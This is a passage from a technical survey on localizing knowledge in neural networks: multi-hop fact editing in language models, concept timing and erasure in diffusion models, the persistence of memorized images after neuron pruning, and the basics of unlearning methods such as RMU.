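Balesni and colleagues then controlled the order of the facts across the layers of Llama 3 8B. They trained the marriage facts into layers 0 to 12 and the birthplace facts into layers 12 to 24, freezing all other layers each time. They trained the model on the two-step questions with no layers frozen. They went through these stages twice. When the model had to answer two-step questions immediately, its accuracy stayed close to chance.

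The experiment doesn't completely rule out order as the problem. The stage with every layer free could have moved some of the facts, and the staged training also made direct answers less accurate. But the models could combine facts in other conditions. Llama had some success when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. It answered about 20 percent of questions when the second fact was a real fact from its original training, such as who created the programming language Scala.

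Models can fail two-step questions even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, couldn't reliably beat guessing on a very simple question of this kind. That failure can't be caused by where the models store their facts.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem is the form of the bridge entity. In training, the model learns to produce "Hay" as an output and, separately, to answer questions that contain "Hay" as an input. In a two-step question, the input to the second lookup is the internal result of the first, and the two forms may not match. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found something similar when they trained the upper layers of their eight-layer model on the missing facts, using internal activations as input instead of words. The model then did much better on the two-step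 questions it had failed. This would also explain why direct prompts in deep layers did so little for IFMET. A second copy of a fact needs to be at a suitable depth and to respond to the bridge entity in the form that the first lookup produces.

### How precisely the places are known

The Madrid example shows that the old fact can reach the answer by a route that the edit doesn't affect, regardless of which map of the layers is right. But it doesn't quite prove that there are two copies. A ROME-style edit responds to the activations that the word "Spain" produces, and the Picasso question doesn't contain that word, so the old fact might come from the same shallow weights in response to a different input. The main evidence against this is that two-step prompts helped only when Zhang and colleagues used them to edit deep layers. The finding by He and colleagues that the same edit has opposite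 effects at different depths also suggests that the fact is stored in more than one place.

However, Wang and Veitch showed that an edit can succeed in a place the model doesn't normally use. IFMET's success at layers 16 to 20 makes those layers a plausible place for the second lookup, but other deep layers might work as well.

The division into shallow layers for direct questions and deep layers for second steps is probably too simple. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, ranked GPT-J's MLP layers by how much they contributed to direct answers at the last token. For nationalities, the top three were layers 20, 24 and 16, while for authors they were 7, 9 and 8. In Qwen3-8B, the pattern also varied with the subject area. (For facts about languages, the published ranking of MLP layers is identical to the one for attention layers, which may be a mistake, so the exact numbers need some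 caution.)

*Back Attention* (2025) instead places general information about an entity in layers 7 to 20, and the step from that information to a specific answer in layers 20 to 31. On that account, even a direct question depends on deep layers, and a two-step question fails when the bridge entity's information arrives so late that only a few of those layers remain. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) still listed the distribution of facts across layers as an open problem.

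Direct questions therefore aren't enough to check whether a fact has been removed, since the edit to Spain's capital would pass that test. Checking would also require questions that depend on the fact indirectly, and nobody knows how many kinds of indirect question would be needed. All of these experiments concern single facts, mostly in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

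## Concepts that move between components as an image or text is denoised

Because every denoising step uses the same weights, a component that matters at one step is present at all the others, but it may do something different there. Most of the evidence concerns single concepts, such as snow, a horse or an artist's style, and not capabilities. (A concept is also a broader target than a memorized training image, where the model reproduces one particular picture.)

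During denoising, three things can change: whether a new prompt still affects the picture, which features are active, and whether altering those features alters the picture. Each needs its own experiment, and evidence of one change is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

### The last moment at which a prompt matters

*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025) studies when a concept becomes fixed, by switching prompts partway through denoising. The test for the concept "old" has three steps.

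1. The model starts from random noise with the prompt "a realistic photo of a person".
2. At some denoising step, the experimenter changes the prompt to "a realistic photo of an old person", and the model finishes the picture.
3. A second model, which can answer questions about images, checks whether the person is old.

They repeated this for switches at every step, with 100 different starting noises. The measure is concept insertion success, or CIS:

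CIS(τ) = share of pictures that show the concept when the switch happens at time τ

Time τ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture). Sammani and colleagues summarize each curve by τ₅₀, the latest time at which the switch still works in at least half of cases. If a switch at τ = 0.6 makes 50 of 100 people old and every later switch ages fewer, τ₅₀ is 0.6. A higher τ₅₀ means the concept settles earlier.

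Some starting noises produce the concept even when it isn't in the prompt. For example, a plain landscape prompt often yields mountains, which the test would wrongly count as successful insertions of "mountain". Sammani and colleagues discarded such noises. Where too few noises remained, they also steered the model away from the concept before the switch.

One study tested about 800 concept descriptions, made by placing each concept in eight contexts, on five image models. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour settled early, age and gender around the middle, and accessories later still. In SDXL, a new prompt introduced after almost 60 percent of the denoising schedule could still add an accessory half the time (τ₅₀ = 0.41).

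Concepts settled earlier in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX than in the three other models. The first two models use a newer method called rectified flow, which removes noise at a different rate, so part of the difference may come from the time scale.

How early a concept had to be added also depended on context. In SDXL, medical scrubs had to be added earlier for a person on a street than for a person in a hospital, while a suit had to be added earlier in the hospital. In a living room, a horse had to be added earlier than a cat. So even within one model, no single step marks when "clothing" or "animals" settle. The curves seem reliable, at least in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where rewording the prompts or using a different model to judge the images left the pattern much the same.

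The drawback of switching early is that it changes more of the rest of the picture. When Sammani and colleagues switched at points where insertion succeeded 30 percent of the time, the new picture's similarity to the original was 0.93, where 1 means identical. At the earlier points where insertion succeeded 90 percent of the time, similarity fell to 0.77.

The reverse experiment, which starts with "old person" and switches to "person", is more relevant to removal. Removal tended to stop working earlier than insertion, so there may be a period when changing the prompt can still add a concept but can no longer remove it. Sammani and colleagues consider this measure less stable and don't rely on it. Dropping a word also isn't quite the opposite of adding one, since "a person" doesn't ask for someone young.

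The test doesn't examine the network's individual components, so it can't show which ones carry a concept, but it does show that what they do depends on the step. After a late switch to "snowy", the network receives that word at every remaining step, through the same weights that would have produced snow earlier. No snow appears, probably because late steps make only small changes to a nearly finished picture.

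### Layout at the first step, style in the middle

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, looked for sparse autoencoder features inside Stable Diffusion 1.4. The autoencoder rewrites an activation x as a weighted sum of a few features from a long list, called a dictionary:

x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + … + a constant

Each D is a feature's direction, and z is how active the feature is.

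Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a U-Net, a network whose "down" blocks shrink the internal grid that represents the picture. After a middle block, "up" blocks enlarge the grid again. Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each of three blocks at the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps. They labelled a feature "dog" if it was active in the parts of the grid where dogs appeared in the finished pictures.

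The features at the first step already showed roughly where objects would end up, even though the model's estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognizable. The predicted and actual regions shared about 26 percent of their combined area. By the middle step, the accuracy of these predictions had almost levelled off.

They then altered features in the middle block. In one experiment, they tried to move one of ten objects into a chosen quarter of the picture, where it would land by chance 25 percent of the time. In another, they added a feature such as "cartoon" or "painting" everywhere and counted a success if the picture became any more similar to that concept. The table's last column gives the average perceptual difference made by the second kind of edit, where 0 means no difference.

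| Step | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit succeeded | Change to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 percent | 69 percent | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35 percent | 93 percent | 0.385 |
| Last | 23 percent | 78 percent | 0.114 |

At the first step, the layout was readable and still easy to change. By the middle step, it was easier to read but mostly fixed. A feature can therefore carry information about the finished picture well before that part of the picture is fixed.

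The results for style seem to contradict Sammani and colleagues, who found that style settles early, but whether a concept has settled depends on how one tries to change it. The prompt switch changes only the words given to the model, and it succeeds only if the finished picture counts as, say, a sketch. Tinaz and colleagues changed the activations directly, at whatever strength they chose, and counted any gain in similarity. A picture may be too far along for a new prompt to turn it into a sketch, yet changing the activations can still give it a cartoonish look.

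In the object experiment, the strength setting was 4,000 for early edits and 400 for middle ones, so the drop from 80 to 35 percent may partly reflect weaker edits. Stronger middle edits might have ruined the picture, though, since they already caused visible distortions. The separate dictionaries also share no features, so Tinaz and colleagues chose style features at the middle step, then looked in the other dictionaries for features with similar labels. Style edits may have worked less well at the first and last steps partly because these features were poor matches.

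### One dictionary for four blocks and fifty steps

In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) avoided the matching problem by training one dictionary of 10,240 features for four U-Net blocks (one down block, the middle block and two up blocks) and all 50 denoising steps of SDXL. The dictionary describes what a block adds (its output minus its input) at each place in the image. Because activations differ between blocks and steps, each block has a small adapter that transforms its activations first, and a further correction depends on the step. With at most 20 active features per activation, the dictionary accounts for about 60 percent of the variation. The other 40 percent might contain parts of a concept.

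To find a concept's features, Lei and Yao generated pictures from pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept. They scored feature j in block b by

score(j, b) = average over steps of (j's share of activity with the concept − its share without)

and kept the ten highest-scoring features in each block. They then checked whether different conditions gave the same ten, using the overlap

overlap = features in both lists / features in either list

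When Lei and Yao moved the window of steps used for scoring, the overlap was 0.735, which means that eight or nine of the ten features stayed the same. Using different halves of the prompts gave an overlap of 0.811, or about nine of ten, and using different starting noise gave 0.525, or about seven of ten. The selection was thus more sensitive to the starting noise than to the window of steps. However, they don't specify how far they moved the window, so the 0.735 doesn't show whether the first and last steps would select the same features.

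Lei and Yao also compared the five leading features at each step of the run with those at the first. In the down block, the overlap fell gradually from 0.746 to 0.485 during denoising. If this is the same overlap measure, a little over three of the original five features were still among the leading five at the end, on average. The overlap also fell in the other three blocks.

The down block's share of a concept's activity generally declined over the run, while the shares of the middle block and one up block grew. The down block still had the largest share for most concepts.

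A block's share can grow without the block becoming more active. Suppose the down block's activity for "horse" falls from 8 to 2 while the middle and up blocks stay at 1 each. The middle block's share then rises from 10 to 25 percent, although its activity hasn't changed. This effect may account for part of the shift, because the down block's activity did fall during denoising. But in examples for trains, benches, horses and airplanes, leading features in the up block became more active as those in the down block faded, so at least some of the movement is real.

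Activity is also different from influence. Lei and Yao show in an appendix that, for small changes,

change in predicted noise ≈ J(b, t) × σ(b) × D(j) × change in z(j)

Here D(j) is the feature's direction, which is the same everywhere, and σ(b) is the typical size of block b's output. The factor J(b, t) describes how the rest of the network responds to a change in block b at step t, and also depends on the picture and the prompt. A feature that is active at both step 1 and step 50 can therefore affect the picture differently at each step. A shared dictionary lets us recognize a feature at another stage, but it doesn't show that the feature has the same function there.

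### Erasing a concept at every block and step

Lei and Yao erase a concept by subtracting its ten features from each block's output at every step:

new output = old output − λ × σ(b) × sum of g(j) w(j) z(j) D(j)

The weight g(j) falls from 1 for the top feature to 0.1 for the tenth, and w(j) varies from step to step around an average of 1. The overall strength λ was 5 for nudity and 10 for other concepts.

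With these settings, the erasure changes the features much more than an ablation would. If λ × g × w equals 1, the subtraction cancels a feature exactly. With λ = 5 and w = 1, it pushes the top feature to four times its original size in the opposite direction, and eight of the ten features end up past zero. Lei and Yao cap the size of the change at each step, which may reduce this overshoot. The erasure can therefore show that pushing against these features suppresses a concept, but not that the features are necessary for drawing it.

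The headline result comes from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. An automatic detector flagged 139 pictures from the unmodified model and 1 after the erasure. Lei and Yao had selected those 139 because the detector flagged them, so the starting rate was necessarily 100 percent. A fairer comparison uses a fixed set of 142 prompts, on which flagged pictures fell from 59 to 1, while the best of five other methods left 16.

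The detector also counts bare feet, bellies and armpits. These made up about two thirds of the original detections, and the only detection left after the erasure was a foot. The reduction is still very large, but Lei and Yao don't measure how the erasure affects ordinary pictures.

None of their experiments isolates the benefit of acting on all four blocks and all 50 steps. When they retrained the dictionary without the block adapters, an erased horse stayed recognizable, and when they retrained it without the step correction, the picture had a visible flaw. But those comparisons test how to build the dictionary, not where or when to apply it. To test that, they could apply the same erasure to the down block alone, or to the first ten steps alone, and count the flagged pictures again. Either restricted version might do nearly as well, since the down block has the largest share of activity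 and the layout forms early.

After Lei and Yao erased a horse or a motorcycle, a person with the same outline sometimes appeared in its place. When they erased a green truck, the green remained and spread into the background. They suggest that the outline persists because the model fixes coarse shapes early. But the erasure was active from the first step, so the outline probably came from something other than the erased features. Artistic styles were also hard to remove. Using 50 features per block instead of ten generally weakened them but did not fully remove them.

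This kind of erasure also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the subtraction.

### A few blocks in a diffusion transformer

Many newer image models replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a stack of blocks that all have the same form. Researchers had earlier adapted causal tracing to U-Nets and, according to *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025), found visual concepts, such as an artist's style, in a small subset of layers. In that paper, Zarei, Basu and colleagues looked for similar subsets in three diffusion transformers.

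They measured how much the words for a concept write into the picture at each block. For word j and place i in the picture,

contribution(i, j) = length of the sum over heads of (attention weight × value of word j × output matrix)

They averaged this over the whole image, many prompts and several starting noises, then ranked the blocks. To check the ranking, they gave the top blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert", and gave the other blocks "the Batman walking through a desert". If Batman disappeared, the top blocks were needed to depict him.

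In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, withholding the artist's name from the four highest-ranked blocks removed the style for about 80 percent of artists, but removing Van Gogh's style required about 12 blocks. Plainer, more abstract styles seemed to need fewer, though this is based on GPT-4o's answers about lists of artists. In FLUX, which has 57 blocks, withholding the names of copyrighted characters from two blocks noticeably weakened those characters, while knowledge of animals was more spread out. The number of blocks needed therefore depends on both the concept and the model, and the ranking doesn't show how many are enough.

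Zarei and colleagues also compared their ranking with a search through every set of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α. The best set lowered a measure of style similarity by 0.081. The six blocks from their ranking lowered it slightly less, by 0.070, but finding them took about 1/28 of the computation.

To remove an artist's style, they retrained five of the 28 blocks so that the model would treat a request for that style as a request for "a painting". Across 30 artists, this erased the styles about as well as retraining the whole model, and did less damage to other styles and to overall picture quality. But the comparison doesn't show that these five blocks are special, because training fewer weights may do less damage wherever those weights are. Wang and Veitch's experiment with randomly chosen attention heads is a good reason to retrain five random blocks for comparison.

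The ranking gives each block a single score for all denoising steps, so a block that writes "Batman" strongly in the first few steps could score the same as one that writes it weakly throughout. This matters little to someone changing the weights, since the change will act at every step. Choosing blocks from measurements at a single step is riskier. If activity shifts as Lei and Yao describe, a search limited to late steps would favour the later blocks and underrate the down block, even though a concept may enter the image there.

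### Text written by denoising

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two masked diffusion language models and tracked the features of one of them, Dream-7B, as it worked on 800 school math problems. The model filled in one blanked-out token at each of 128 steps. At each step, the researchers compared the most active features at every still-blank position with those from the step before.

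The result depended on the order in which the model filled in the blanks. With a random order, features changed little from one step to the next. With two orders that first filled in the positions where the model was most confident, features at blank positions changed more at the start and then settled, while features in deep layers kept changing after a position was filled. With the random order, the model solved only 8 percent of the problems, compared with 56 and 59 percent with the other two, so stable features do not indicate that the model is working well.

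Early and late features can also differ even when neighbouring steps have similar features. Suppose a position has ten leading features and one is replaced at every step. Neighbouring lists then share nine of their eleven distinct features, an overlap of 0.82, but after ten steps none of the original features may be left. Wang and colleagues' stability measure compares only neighbouring steps, so it can't measure how far the features drift over a whole run.

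Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, tracked features from the first denoising step to the last in four models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. They studied topic (sports or business), sentiment and formality, which are broader than single facts but are properties of a text rather than capabilities. For each property, they selected features that distinguish the two kinds of text and measured when those features became more active.

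As with images, text features change at different times depending on the concept and the model. In MDLM, a small model that takes 1,024 steps, half of the change in the topic features had occurred by step 22, while the sentiment features took until step 232. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter of the run. In the deepest layer studied in LLaDA, the sentiment features grew mostly at the start, while growth in the topic and formality features was more spread out. But these timings are based only on how active the features are, and a sports feature may become active because the text already contains sports words, not because it is about to cause more of them.

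Zhou and colleagues then used the timings to decide when to intervene. They divided the run into periods and pushed the features hardest in those where they normally grow most:

strength in period p = α × (share of growth in p) / (largest share in any period)

The table compares this with steering equally strongly at every step. Results are averaged over separate tests of the three attributes. The attribute score is a classifier's confidence, in percent, that the text has the intended attribute. Without steering, it was 31 to 35. Another language model rated fluency from 1 to 5.

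| Model | Attribute score, every step | Attribute score, timed | Fluency, no steering | Fluency, every step | Fluency, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5 | 89.1 | 2.32 | 2.06 | 2.15 |
| SEDD | 97.7 | 89.1 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 95.0 | 84.8 | 3.56 | 2.56 | 2.97 |
| Dream | 99.5 | 98.8 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 2.21 |

In MDLM, timing the push improved the text with almost no loss of control. In SEDD and LLaDA, the text improved but the attribute became weaker, as one would expect from pushing less overall. When Zhou and colleagues matched the two methods on attribute score, the timed method produced better text in 82 percent of comparisons, but when they matched on text quality, it gave the higher attribute score in only 47 percent. The advantage of good timing is therefore less clear than the 82 percent result alone suggests.

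The MDLM result suggests that intervening at many of the steps was unnecessary for adding an attribute, but removing one might still require it. Each step works on the output of the step before, so if an experimenter suppressed "sports" only at the start, later steps might bring it back, as later layers make up for an ablated attention head.

The main experiments in both language studies add attributes rather than remove them, so they don't test this possibility. A direct test would suppress the features found at early steps, first only at those steps and then throughout the run, and check whether other features restore the topic. Repeating this test with the features found at late steps would show whether the two sets can substitute for each other.

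## Memorized images that survive the pruning of the neurons found for them

A memorized training image is more specific than a concept such as snow, so it should be easier to locate. In 2024, two groups reported that they had found the neurons or weights behind memorized images in Stable Diffusion, and that switching them off mostly stopped the copying for the captions they tested. Two years later, a team that included every member of one of those groups showed that other inputs could still make the model produce most of the images.

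Researchers distinguish verbatim memorization, where the model returns a near-perfect copy, from template memorization, where it copies only part of a picture, for example reproducing a phone case but varying its printed pattern. Most of the work uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, because researchers have a list of 500 captions that make it reproduce training images, wholly or in part. They have no comparable list for newer models, whose developers removed more of the duplicate images that cause most memorization.

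### A few neurons for each picture

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, searched the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the U-Net. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a text embedding, a list of vectors. In cross-attention, the queries come from the unfinished picture, while the keys and values come from the text:

values = text embedding × value matrix

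This formula doesn't include the picture or the step number, so a value neuron has the same output at every denoising step. Only the way attention uses that output can change.

An ordinary prompt leads to different pictures when the starting noise changes, but with a memorized prompt the model moves toward the same picture from the first step, whatever the noise. Their method, NeMo, measures how similar this first step is across different starting noise, then searches in two stages for the neurons responsible.

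1. It switches off neurons whose activity on the caption is far outside their normal range, and keeps lowering the bar until the first moves are no more alike than for ordinary prompts. It also adds the most active neurons in each layer if necessary.
2. It switches the neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and keeps off only those whose return brings the similarity back.

For verbatim memorization, this left a median of four neurons per caption, and just one for 28 captions. Switching off these neurons lowered the typical similarity between the output and the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 means identical. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. General picture quality hardly changed even with 750 neurons off.

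Two of the neurons accounted for 17 percent of the verbatim cases. One was associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, so each seems to respond to a kind of picture rather than a single picture. Hintersdorf and colleagues noted that the neurons they found trigger the copying, while other parts of the U-Net carry it out. If so, deleting the neurons stops the caption from triggering the copying but may leave the picture in the model.

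### Weights that many memorized pictures share

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, looked instead at the feed-forward layers (another name for MLP layers) of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They adapted Wanda, a method for shrinking language models, which scores each weight by

score = size of the weight × size of the input it receives

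The pruning method set a weight to zero if its score on memorized captions was in the top 1 percent of its row and higher than its score on an empty prompt.

When Chavhan and colleagues repeated the selection with ten different sets of ten captions, they found much the same weights each time. Pruning the weights found with any one set also reduced copying for captions outside that set. They concluded that memorization occupies a small, possibly unique part of the model. Unlike NeMo's claim, theirs locates memorized images only as a group, not individually.

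They also trained the model further on data in which 100 pictures appeared 50 times each. A standard test for extracting training images found that the model had memorized 8 of the 100. After pruning, the test found none. But the test involves generating many pictures from each prompt and looking for near-duplicates, so it can't detect a picture that the model reproduces only in response to another kind of input.

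### Inputs that bring the pictures back

In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tried other kinds of input. A text embedding is a list of numbers, and most such lists correspond to no sentence. Without changing any weights, the researchers adjusted an embedding for each memorized picture, over a limited number of rounds, to make the pruned model more likely to produce that picture.

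The main results cover the 112 verbatim cases among the 500 captions. A separate copy-detection network compared ten generated images with the original, which counted as reproduced if at least one had a similarity above 0.7. The last column of the table gives the FID, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real photographs overall, where lower is better.

| Model | Reproduced from the caption | Reproduced after the search | FID |
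|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 98 percent | | 14.4 |
| NeMo | 20 percent | 99 percent | 15.2 |
| Wanda, 1 percent of weights | 0 percent | 72 percent | 16.9 |
| Wanda, 10 percent of weights | 0 percent | 1 percent | 37.3 |

Pruning ten times as many weights with Wanda made the search fail, but it also made the generated pictures much worse, especially for prompts similar to the memorized captions. NeMo failed even when Kowalczuk and colleagues alternated between pruning and searching. In each of five rounds, the search found inputs that brought back at least 99 percent of the memorized pictures. In some cases, NeMo eventually found no more neurons to remove although the model was still copying.

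The search requires the model's weights and the picture itself, so it can test whether a known picture is still in the model but can't discover unknown ones. Kowalczuk and colleagues also looked for ordinary text prompts that would bring the pictures back, and found none. Pruning therefore gives some protection against people who can only give the model text prompts. It is less useful to a developer who has promised to delete a picture or plans to publish the weights.

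### Could the search have put the picture there?

One objection is that an input tuned to produce a picture might supply the picture itself. The embedding has room for it, with 59,136 numbers compared with only 16,384 in the compressed image that Stable Diffusion works on. Kowalczuk and colleagues confirmed the problem by running the search for 1,000 rounds on 100 ordinary photographs that the model hadn't memorized. The search reproduced all of them.

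Reproducing a picture is therefore evidence that the model memorized it only if the search was short. In the unpruned model, memorized pictures took about 10 rounds to reproduce, while the ordinary photographs took about 500. Pictures the model had generated itself from ordinary captions took about 200, so the difficulty of drawing photographs doesn't fully explain the difference. Kowalczuk and colleagues set the limit at 50 rounds for this reason.

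The figure of 500 rounds is for typical similarity, and some images passed the threshold earlier. The table shows how many images passed it in at least one of ten attempts.

| Rounds of search | After NeMo | After Wanda | Non-memorized pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 percent | 2 percent | 0 percent |
| 25 | 94 percent | 49 percent | 0 percent |
| 50 | 99 percent | 73 percent | 2 percent |
| 150 | 99 percent | 91 percent | 25 percent |

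(The paper gives slightly different figures for 50 rounds in different places, 72 or 73 percent for Wanda and 0 or 2 percent for the control.)

This answers the objection for NeMo, because a single round of search from the original caption was usually enough, which leaves little opportunity to encode a picture in the input. Wanda evidently made the search harder, but the gap from the control is still very large. The search also worked when it started from random numbers, reproducing 99 percent of the pictures after NeMo and 78 percent after Wanda in 50 rounds, so it didn't depend on information left in the caption's embedding.

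When the researchers capped the length of the embedding vectors at the shortest length they could get from real text, memorized images still reappeared within 50 rounds, even after pruning, while non-memorized images took 10,000. However, the comparison with non-memorized images seems to have used the unpruned model. Searching the pruned models for images they had never memorized would have been a cleaner control.

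The choice of model is a bigger limitation. Kowalczuk and colleagues repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 2.0, where they could identify only 32 clearly memorized pictures. The search recovered all of them after NeMo and 53 percent after Wanda. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model, but both models are old U-Nets from the same family, and it may not carry over to the diffusion transformers that have replaced them.

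### Triggers, activations and weights

The images survived pruning, so the two methods didn't delete them. But they might still be stored in a specific place that the methods missed, which is why Kowalczuk and colleagues ran three tests of locality.

The researchers first examined where the triggers lie, that is, the embeddings that reproduce a picture. For one memorized picture, they searched from 100 random starting points, and every search found a trigger. The triggers were, if anything, further apart than the starting points. Starting from the embeddings of 100 unrelated captions gave the same result. Blocking inputs that resemble the original caption would therefore not be enough to prevent the picture from being reproduced. But this test provides little evidence about where the picture is stored in the weights, because 100 different inputs could all lead to the same component.

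The next test compared activations at the first denoising step, with the starting noise held fixed. In the layers that NeMo and Wanda prune, activations for the 100 triggers differed from each other about as much as activations for 100 captions of different memorized pictures, though the differences were slightly smaller in Wanda's layers. The result for NeMo's layers adds little, because activations there are the embedding multiplied by a matrix, so scattered embeddings almost always produce scattered activations.

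The layers that process the picture itself are more informative, and their results are more mixed. In some of them, such as the query layers of self-attention, activations varied clearly more across captions for different pictures than across triggers for the same picture, and the difference grew with depth. Activations still varied a lot across the triggers, but some of the routes to the picture may already be converging at the first step.

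The last test measured whether a pruning method selects the same weights for different triggers of the same picture. Agreement is the share of weights selected for either trigger that were selected for both, the same kind of overlap that Lei and Yao used for features. With Wanda, agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. With NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others. The higher figures mean little, because NeMo selected nothing in three of its seven layers, which the measure counts as perfect agreement. Most of the neurons it selected were in the first layer.

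An agreement of 0.6 isn't low, however. If two triggers each select 100 weights and 75 are shared, the agreement is 75/125, or 0.6. Two random selections of 1 percent of the weights would have an agreement of about 0.005. But agreement was no higher between triggers for the same picture than between captions for different pictures, which counts against locality. The weights that these methods find are therefore not specific to a picture.

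That fits with the results of Chavhan and colleagues, who found much the same weights for different captions. They took the overlap as evidence that memorization has a location, while Kowalczuk and colleagues take a similar overlap as evidence that a particular picture doesn't have one. Both could be right, since a model might have weights that are generally active when it copies, without having a separate set for each picture. Part of the overlap may also come from the score, which tends to be higher for large weights whatever the prompt.

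NeMo and Wanda search different kinds of layer, so they can't select the same weights, yet both suppressed copying from the caption. As with the attention heads that Wang and Veitch edited, a successful intervention in one place doesn't show that the behaviour is located there.

The July 2025 version of *Finding Dori* called memorization "less local than assumed" in its title. By October, Kowalczuk and colleagues had changed this to "not local", and the final title makes no claim about location. The July wording fits the evidence best, because the tests show that these two methods don't isolate a memorized image but don't rule out that another method could.

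### Retraining all the weights

As an alternative to pruning, Kowalczuk and colleagues propose adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the model against many triggers and can change every weight in the U-Net.

1. They generate substitutes for each memorized picture, with similar content but different details, using a pruned model.
2. They search for embeddings that still trigger the original, starting alternately from the caption and from random numbers.
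3. They train the model to produce the substitutes in response to those triggers, and mix in ordinary pictures and captions to preserve its other abilities.
4. They repeat the search and training, because the model's triggers change as its weights do.

After five passes over the 112 pictures, the model reproduced none of them from the captions and 2 percent after a 50-round search. This took under three hours on one graphics processor. The FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6, but two automatic models of human preference ranked its pictures below the original model's. A further round of ordinary training closed most of that gap and brought back only 3 percent of the memorized pictures.

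The 2 percent figure depends on how hard one searches. With 100 rounds from random starting points, the search recovered 29 percent of the pictures from the same model. The closest comparison is the 8 percent of non-memorized pictures that passed after 100 rounds, though those searches started from captions. So some trace of the memorized pictures probably survived. When the researchers also used 100-round searches during training, the figure fell to 5 percent, so the removal seems to be about as thorough as the search used in training.

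Other kinds of retraining did worse. SISS, a method for making a model forget individual images, left 39 percent of the images recoverable. Two methods designed to remove whole concepts left 97 and 98 percent. Training on ordinary images alone left 98 percent, so the benefit doesn't come simply from changing the weights.

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that removal has to act on the whole model, and point out that LoRA, a form of training that takes less compute, failed even after 50 passes. But they applied LoRA to all the fully connected layers, and in one version to the convolutional layers too. LoRA limits how complicated the change to each layer can be, but here it hardly limited where the change could occur, so its failure is weak evidence about where removal has to act.

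A better test would train a few layers without that limit, against the same triggers, and compare the result with training the whole model. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that changing all the weights is enough, but not that it is necessary. Training against many triggers may matter more than the number of weights changed, although NeMo's failure over five rounds shows that new triggers alone don't make a method that only deletes neurons work.

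### Several routes to one picture

Kowalczuk and colleagues describe the triggers as sending denoising along different paths to the same picture. They based this on comparing activations at the first step and pictures after the last, and didn't measure whether the paths stay separate in between. The paths might merge after a few steps, in which case the later steps would be a better place to look for something that all the triggers share.

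One of their experiments bears on this indirectly. It varied the number of denoising steps from which Wanda selects weights, normally the first 10 of 50. When Wanda used only the first step, the search later recovered 79 percent of the pictures, compared with 73 percent for 10 steps and 59 percent for all 50. Using more steps helped, but most of the pictures still survived. The improvement may also come from pruning more weights, since Wanda removes every weight selected at any of the steps.

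*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) gives some reason to expect that different triggers for a memorized image lead to a similar internal state. It reports that memorized images produce "spiky" activations, concentrated on a few neurons, while new images produce more evenly spread ones. Kowalczuk and colleagues use this to explain why triggers are so common, since an input need not be exact as long as it steers the model into that state. But concentration on a few neurons is also a kind of locality, so it would be worth testing whether switching off those neurons throughout denoising blocks all the triggers at once.

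Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, identified another place where a caption may have its effect. They found that the words of a memorized caption contribute little to the copying. The main influence is the padding that fills the unused token positions, which in Stable Diffusion repeats the end-of-text marker. Masking part of the padding suppressed the copying without lowering picture quality. Like NeMo's neurons, though, the padding is part of the route from the caption to the picture, and a random embedding can trigger the picture without any caption.

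The relation between inputs and pictures is many-to-many. Di, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, generated 20 images per caption and found that a single caption could lead to copies of as many as 17 different training pictures. Copying of foreground objects also persisted after NeMo and after Wanda, even with the ordinary captions. A test that detects only copies of the whole picture would miss this, although the copied object may be the part that someone has a right to have removed.

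## Using location to choose which weights to unlearn

Kowalczuk and colleagues removed memorized pictures from Stable Diffusion by retraining the whole U-Net. Developers who want to remove hazardous knowledge from a language model must also decide whether to retrain the whole model or only part of it. Several groups report that choosing the right layers makes unlearning more thorough or less damaging. But in the most carefully controlled test, training the weights that held the knowledge worked no better than training randomly chosen ones. These results conflict partly because the studies compared different things.

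### How unlearning works and what WMDP measures

An unlearning method starts with a forget set, such as texts on dangerous biology, and a retain set of ordinary text. It then trains the model to reduce the sum of two losses:

total loss = forgetting loss + α × retaining loss

The forgetting loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the retaining loss penalizes damage to everything else, and α sets the balance between the two. In gradient ascent, the simplest method, the forgetting loss rewards the model for giving the forget set a low probability. Nothing limits how low that probability can go, so this training can wreck the model.

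A gentler method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It works on the activations at a chosen layer:

forgetting loss = ‖activations on forget text − c·u‖²

retaining loss = ‖activations on retain text − the original model's activations on it‖²

Here u is a random direction that stays fixed during training, and c sets how far the activations should move along it. Later layers then receive something close to noise when the text is about the forbidden subject, and roughly what they received before when it isn't.

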